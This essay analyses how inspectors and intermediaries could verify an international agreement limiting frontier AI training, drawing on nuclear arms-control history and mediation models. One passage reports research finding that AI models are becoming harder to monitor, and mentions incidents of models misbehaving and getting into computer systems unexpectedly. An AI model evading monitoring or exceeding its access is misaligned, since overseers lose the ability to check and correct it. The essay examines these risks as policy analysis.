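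The proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would coordinate the checks. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and that limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the higher one. The proposal also restricts research on better algorithms, which would make the limits less effective.

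Belfield's agency is closer to a neutral intermediary, because a permanent staff would apply common rules to everyone. But it would have trouble winning over China, because it would begin among American allies and use access to chips as its main reward, while the United States has been tightening the controls that keep those chips from Chinese companies. The Chinese government would probably see the agency's certificate as another form of export licence.

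Scher and colleagues give China equal standing from the start and let both powers use their own intelligence services for verification. This is more realistic about trust, but the technical body would answer to the two countries it inspects, and the plan does not depend on that body being neutral. The plan would also require much more than either government has discussed, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. They suggest working toward it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

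The kind of inspector needed depends largely on where an agreement sets its limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found four that set such a limit, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Reaching the highest limit in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, which a satellite would almost certainly detect, while reaching the lowest takes about 290. They also found that the proposals focus more on policing known chips than on finding hidden ones, the task most likely to become impossible as limits fall.

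### Whether inspection could work at all

Training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which an inspector could detect. The finished model fits on a few disks and leaves no physical trace. An inspector who sees a data center also learns less than one who sees a uranium enrichment plant, because the same data center can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next. The common objection that software leaves no physical trace is weak against a rule on the largest training runs today, but it becomes stronger with each year of algorithmic progress.

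Secrecy is a harder problem, because a data centre may hold a company's most valuable property and also do work for the armed forces. An information barrier like the one the Trilateral Initiative designed for plutonium could in principle let an inspector learn whether a training run stayed under the limit and nothing else. But the plutonium version had to test only three fixed properties. AI chips and training methods change every year, so whoever maintained an AI version would have to keep certifying and authenticating it. Scher and colleagues concede that verification under their plan might leak sensitive information. Excluding military data centres would make an agreement easier to sign, but a country that wanted to cheat could then hide banned work in them.

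Tests cannot yet establish that a model is safe, and some of the evidence that inspectors would use is getting worse. Companies often have one AI system monitor another by reading what it does and the reasoning it writes along the way. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how audits, monitoring and incident investigations might become harder. In December the UK AI Security Institute published results from its testing of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

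The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitoring matters because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and in recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, some did not. If monitoring keeps getting weaker, an inspector investigating such an incident might have a complete log and still not know why the model acted as it did. The findings do not affect the counting of chips, which is a reason to start with chips, although limiting them only helps if compute remains a reasonable indicator of how dangerous a system is.

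The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that an inspector would have to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that private companies are leading the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. An inspectorate that recruited from this group would employ people who have friends at the companies under inspection and may own shares in them. The UK institute's work suggests that a public body can hire capable testers, but the institute relies on companies' cooperation, which an inspector could not count on.

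Outside auditors may supply some of the missing expertise. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies would also announce a process for internal controls by then, including checks that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promises are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

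An auditor hired by an AI company is not neutral between that company and its government, let alone between the United States and China. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is to have another body license them and inspect their work. An international body could check company audits much as the IAEA checks a country's own nuclear accounts. It would need access to the auditors' records, and Chinese companies would need auditors whose work the US government would trust.

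## When intermediaries changed an agreement and when they did not

An inspectorate for frontier AI would take years to build, so governments have reason to ask what earlier intermediaries achieved. A few supplied working parts of a treaty, while others did careful work that no government used. Some rivals also checked each other without an intermediary.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Service | Who appointed and paid | Access | Did both rivals want a deal? | Result |
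|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Design of test-ban monitoring | Governments | None, and data from only one buried explosion | Both were ready to talk | Plan in dispute within five months |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | Design and trials of monitoring | Governments | Data that states chose to send | Only towards the end | Basis of the test-ban treaty's network |
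| NRDC and the Soviet academy, from 1986 | Measurements near test sites | A private group and a state academy | Three Soviet stations, closed during Soviet tests | Moscow did, Washington did not | Evidence of compliance, and two station sites in later rules |
| IAEA in North Korea, 1992–1993 | Inspection | Member states | Declared sites, but not two suspected waste stores | No | Inspectors exposed a false declaration but got no further |
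| IAEA in Iran since 2025 | Inspection | Member states | Very little since the bombing | No | No assurance either way |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | Design of inspections that protect secrets | The United States, Russia and the IAEA | Planned yes-or-no results on secret plutonium | At first | A machine and a draft agreement, never used |
| ICRC on blinding lasers | Medical evidence and legal drafting | A Swiss assembly, with mostly government donors | None needed | Yes, by 1995 | A narrow ban |
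| ICRC on autonomous weapons | Legal drafting | As above | None needed | No | Talks on an undefined "instrument" |
| US–Chinese nuclear glossary, 2008 | Definitions | Each side chose its team, and Washington paid for the American work | None needed | No deal was in view | An agreed text with little sign of use |
| Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, since 2019 | Definitions and meetings | The two institutes and two foundations | None needed | Unclear | Two lists, absent from official texts |
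| INF Treaty inspections, 1988–2001 | Mutual inspection without a third party | The two governments | Missile sites and one factory in each country | Yes | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| ABACC, since 1991 | Joint inspection | Argentina and Brazil | Nuclear sites in both countries | Yes | Still operating |

An intermediary's work entered a binding agreement only when both rivals wanted one. Full negotiations began sixteen years after the seismologists produced their basic design. The ICRC helped to ban blinding lasers but has not secured a ban on autonomous weapons.

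Willingness was not enough, however. In 1958 both superpowers were ready to discuss a test ban, but the experts based their plan on too little data, and the next round of tests undermined it. The Trilateral Initiative began with two willing governments but took so long that they lost interest.

Intermediaries that had to enter a country were the most vulnerable if its government became less willing to cooperate. North Korea and Iran could both keep IAEA inspectors away from the most important sites, whereas an ICRC lawyer can draft a rule without anyone's permission.

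The source of funding is a weaker predictor of results than one might expect. The US Defense Department paid for a seismic array in Norway, and Washington paid for the AVNG, a plutonium-measuring machine that Russia built. Moscow still cooperated in both cases, probably because Soviet or Russian experts took part in the work.

### Americans and Soviets at each other's gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Earlier agreements had limited missiles in fixed silos, which each side could count by satellite. INF missiles were smaller and sat on launchers that could move at night, so satellites alone could not count them.

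Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of negotiation. In the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it expected inspectors to study weapons that the treaty would not cover. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have exposed their stealth technology and radar to Soviet inspectors. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

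In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed closely inspecting just one missile factory. A sensor there would recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments signed, although everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still conceal some violations.

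American inspectors then lived beside the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside a plant in Magna, Utah. Other teams visited bases at short notice. The banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 missiles covered by the treaty.

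A neutral inspector would have added little. If one government obstructed inspectors at its factory gate, the other could do the same at its own. Each also trusted its own officers more than it would have trusted an outsider. An international staff might have made things worse, since it could have included people from countries that wanted to learn how to build such missiles.

A third party might have been more useful after the inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, and Russia denied it. The two governments could argue the matter in the treaty's commission, but the treaty gave nobody the role of judging it. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers, but American officials stayed away, and the United States left the treaty that August. A neutral body with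 access to the missile and its test records could have produced findings for other governments to consider. It probably would not have saved the treaty, because American officials had already reached their conclusion from their own intelligence.

### A joint agency for Argentina and Brazil

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil had uranium enrichment programmes that the IAEA did not inspect. They refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. After civilian governments replaced military ones in both countries, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants.

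In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that oversees the agency.

The IAEA joined through a further agreement that December, which entered into force in 1994. It inspects alongside ABACC but draws its own conclusions. Argentina and Brazil could already reassure each other, so the IAEA mostly helped convince other countries, which had reason to worry that two neighbours who inspected only each other might agree to overlook each other's bombs.

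In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it needed to protect its technology. The two sides settled on limited access.

Argentina and Brazil showed through ABACC that rivals can run an inspectorate together, but the conditions were unusually good. They had similar nuclear programmes, and neither seriously expected the other to attack. Little of what an Argentine inspector saw in Brazil would have helped Argentina win a war, whereas an American inspector could learn much more of military value in a Chinese data centre.

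### Why governments delegate

*Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies centralisation and independence as the two key properties of these organisations. Centralisation lets an organisation do a job once instead of leaving every member to do it separately, and independence lets it reach conclusions that would look partisan coming from a member state. The paper assumes that states use organisations to achieve their own ends.

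The test-ban seismologists learned that centralising was useful when they replaced four data centres with one. The IAEA secretariat applied its 8 kg figure for plutonium to both American allies and adversaries, which showed useful independence.

The INF inspectors were neither centralised nor independent, since each government ran its own teams. ABACC is centralised but belongs to the two countries it inspects. States can evidently do without independent inspectors when they have enough access to check for themselves.

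In *The Independence of International Organizations*, Haftel and Thompson (2006) criticized scholars for assuming that international organizations had some independence without defining or measuring it. A single judgment about the IAEA's independence would hide the difference between its staff and the governments on its Board.

### When a biased go-between is easier to believe

Abbott and Snidal's argument concerns organisations that do a job for states. Another group of theories concerns how a go-between can change what rivals believe about each other. Governments often exaggerate their willingness to fight, so each has reason to doubt what its rival says.

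A neutral messenger seems the obvious remedy. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On*, argues that a biased one may work better. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just seized. They did not believe him, although he was right. Kydd thinks this was because Washington leaned towards Britain and would have issued the same warning if Britain had been bluffing. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milosevic to give way over Kosovo, and Russian officials had warned Milosevic to take a NATO ground attack seriously. Russia was known to favour Serbia, so the warning was credible. (Three months of bombing may also have helped.)

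In Kydd's model, one state does not know how willing its opponent is to fight. The mediator has some independent but imperfect information and prefers to avoid war. Suppose the state holds 60% of a disputed territory and has a 40% chance of winning a war. If it thinks its opponent will fight, it will give up some territory but keep at least 40%.

A mediator who cares only about peace will always warn a state that its opponent is ready to fight, because war is less likely if the state demands less. The state knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who also wants the state to keep as much territory as possible would tell it when the opponent was weak, so the state can believe that mediator's warnings. If the bias is extreme, however, the mediator will encourage large demands regardless of the risk.

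*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) discusses a model by Rauchhaus in which an impartial mediator can be believed under certain conditions. Bias can therefore help make a mediator credible, but it isn't required.

Kydd's logic fits the reception of NRDC's seismic project. NRDC wanted a test ban, so American officials who opposed one could discount its evidence that the Soviet Union was complying. The same evidence would have been more persuasive coming from someone who had hoped to catch the Soviet Union cheating.

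Joint teams such as ABACC's can solve this problem because each government hears from someone on its own side. This may explain why equal representation has often worked where nobody was strictly neutral.

### When a go-between has nothing to add

Kydd assumes that the mediator knows something. Fey and Ramsay ask what happens if everything the mediator knows comes from the two rivals.

Their example has two countries in dispute over something worth 1. Suppose that country A would win a war with probability 0.4, and that war would cost it 0.1. It does not know whether war would cost country B 0.1 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely. A can safely demand 0.5, which B will accept in either case. It can also demand 0.9, which B will accept only if its costs are high. The larger demand is worth

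$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) = 0.6$$

This is better than 0.5, so A takes the gamble and faces a 50% chance of war.

If B's costs are high, it would get 0.1 by saying so and 0.5 by pretending they are low. B therefore has a reason to lie to A, and the same reason to lie to a mediator who will pass the message on. B can safely tell the truth to a mediator who keeps it secret, but then A learns nothing. In both cases the mediator doesn't change the outcome, however many trips they make between the capitals.

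Fey and Ramsay prove this for a broad class of crises and for mediators with any preferences. They assume that either country can reject a settlement and fight, that each is uncertain about the other's costs or resolve, and that the mediator cannot offer rewards or threaten penalties. A mediator with an independent source of information can still help. In 1990 the American envoy Robert Gates used US intelligence and war games to show India and Pakistan that neither would gain from a war.

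The evidence broadly supports Fey and Ramsay's prediction. When they tested it on attempts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985, they found that passing information had no effect if the mediator had no independent source of information. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in Civil War Mediation* (2020) found a strong link between a mediator's diplomatic knowledge and peace agreements in civil wars from 1989 to 2005. Knowledgeable mediators may also have more influence, so knowledge may not fully explain the link.

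Seismologists and IAEA inspectors had their own measurements, so the IAEA did not have to choose between North Korea's account and Washington's. By contrast, an unofficial AI dialogue that relied on what American and Chinese participants said about their governments' resolve would add little.

Glossaries are a partial exception. Fey and Ramsay's result does not cover coordination problems, and rivals who both want to understand a word have no reason to mislead each other about it. But their interests conflict again once a definition decides which weapons a country may keep. Experts could agree on "detonator" much more easily than China and the United States could agree on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

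### How keeping a secret can prevent a war

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by making a different assumption about what the rivals are hiding. In its model, each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak, and its strength affects what its opponent would gain from war. The mediator has no private sources of information, hears each side separately, and wants to make war as unlikely as possible.

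Take some invented numbers. The rivals dispute something worth 1, and war would destroy a fifth of it. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country that fights a weak one gets 80% of what is left, or 0.64, while equally matched countries get 0.4 each. The best plan for the mediator is then:

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes equal shares |
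| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.64 for the strong side 69% of the time, and equal shares 31% of the time |
| Both strong | Proposes equal shares 43% of the time, and otherwise gives up, which leads to war |

A strong country that is offered half cannot tell whether its opponent is weak. Given the odds, it would expect exactly 0.5 from fighting, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak country is better off telling the truth, because if it claimed to be strong the mediator might walk out and leave it to fight a strong opponent. War breaks out only when both sides are strong and the mediator gives up:

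$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.57 \approx 14\%$$

If the two sides told each other their strength directly, a strong country would never accept an even split with an opponent it knew to be weak. Weak countries would then gain more from bluffing. To deter bluffing, talks between two countries that both claimed to be strong would have to fail 82% of the time, which would raise the overall chance of war to 21%.

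Hörner and colleagues also show that this mediator prevents as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to enforce decisions, which is encouraging for any body that can only make recommendations to Washington and Beijing. Their result differs from Fey and Ramsay's because the two models assume that countries hide different things. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a country hides its cost of war, which matters to its opponent only as a guide to what it will accept. In Hörner and colleagues' model, it hides its military strength, which also changes what the opponent would get by fighting.

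The Trilateral Initiative's machine similarly limited what the inspector learned, showing only whether an item had passed. Secrets can also be less likely to leak through a machine than through a diplomat who talks informally with both delegations.

Hörner and colleagues find that mediation may do no better than direct talks without the mediator's threat to give up. That threat is the weak point, because an international secretariat that exists to keep states talking would find it hard to walk away, especially if war might follow. The IAEA's patience with Iran is sensible diplomacy, but it is the opposite of what the model implies a mediator should do.

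### When inspectors learn too much

The mediation models are about bargaining before a deal, whereas Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control is about whether a deal can survive inspection. It assumes that inspections cost little, never lead to a false accusation, and can only improve the watching state's position in a conflict.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. They expect the danger that inspections will reveal too much to be greatest when a site holds several kinds of secret, or when a closed government has many secrets to lose.

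In Iraq in the 1990s, the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his security. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then stop relying on British protection. AI laboratories could have similar worries, since an inspection might show that a company was further behind than its government had claimed.

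The INF negotiations fit the model well, because the treaty became possible after the Americans designed less revealing inspections. The failure of talks on a missile freeze in 1964 and the success of the SALT I talks a few years later also fit it well. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites, which let each superpower count the other's missiles without entering its territory.

The Trilateral Initiative is harder to explain, because its scientists had largely solved the problem of secrecy, yet neither the United States nor Russia signed. The model assumes that a state will arm unless a deal stops it, and that probably was not true here. By 2002 neither country seriously feared that the other would turn its surplus plutonium back into bombs, so they had little to gain from an agreement, however good the inspections were.

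When applied to AI, the model also omits the harm an agreement could do to civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the fact that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want arms control to restrict the valuable civilian ones. A limit on AI chips would affect hospitals and banks as well as armies, so even if an inspection were perfectly safe, the two governments might reject it because they disliked the limit it enforced.

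### The selection problem

Intermediaries look more effective than they are because governments often call them in when already close to agreement, and because historians remember the ones that succeeded. Thompson and Snidal, in *International organization*, conclude from two centuries of history that international organisations have generally followed deeper changes in world politics rather than driven them. On that view, the end of the Cold War produced the test-ban treaty, and the seismologists happened to have a design ready.

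The bias can also make mediation look less useful than it was. Kydd expects mediators to appear mostly in stubborn disputes, because a state ready to make large concessions rarely needs help. Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those from 1990 to 2001. If the mediated crises were the hardest ones, a simple count of successes would understate how much mediation helped.

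Comparing the same two rivals at different times reduces the problem. The two rounds of INF talks involved the same governments and missiles but different inspection plans. The comparison is still imperfect because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the rounds and wanted a deal more than his predecessors had.

An intermediary's influence can also show in details that an agreement would probably have lacked without it. The test-ban treaty's seismic network closely resembles the one planned for the seismologists' last trial, which is good evidence that the seismologists shaped the network, though not that they caused the ban. The ICRC's influence on the 2023 text about autonomous weapons is less certain, and nobody has shown that the 2008 nuclear glossary had a comparable influence on a later negotiation.

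Failed intermediaries are harder to study because many leave no record, and few people write about dialogues that ended quickly. Some successes are also hidden from the public, such as when an ICRC delegate privately persuades captors to stop abusing prisoners. Outsiders know about the Shaikh Group's secret AI meetings in 2023 only because a newspaper reported them, and still cannot tell whether the meetings changed anything.
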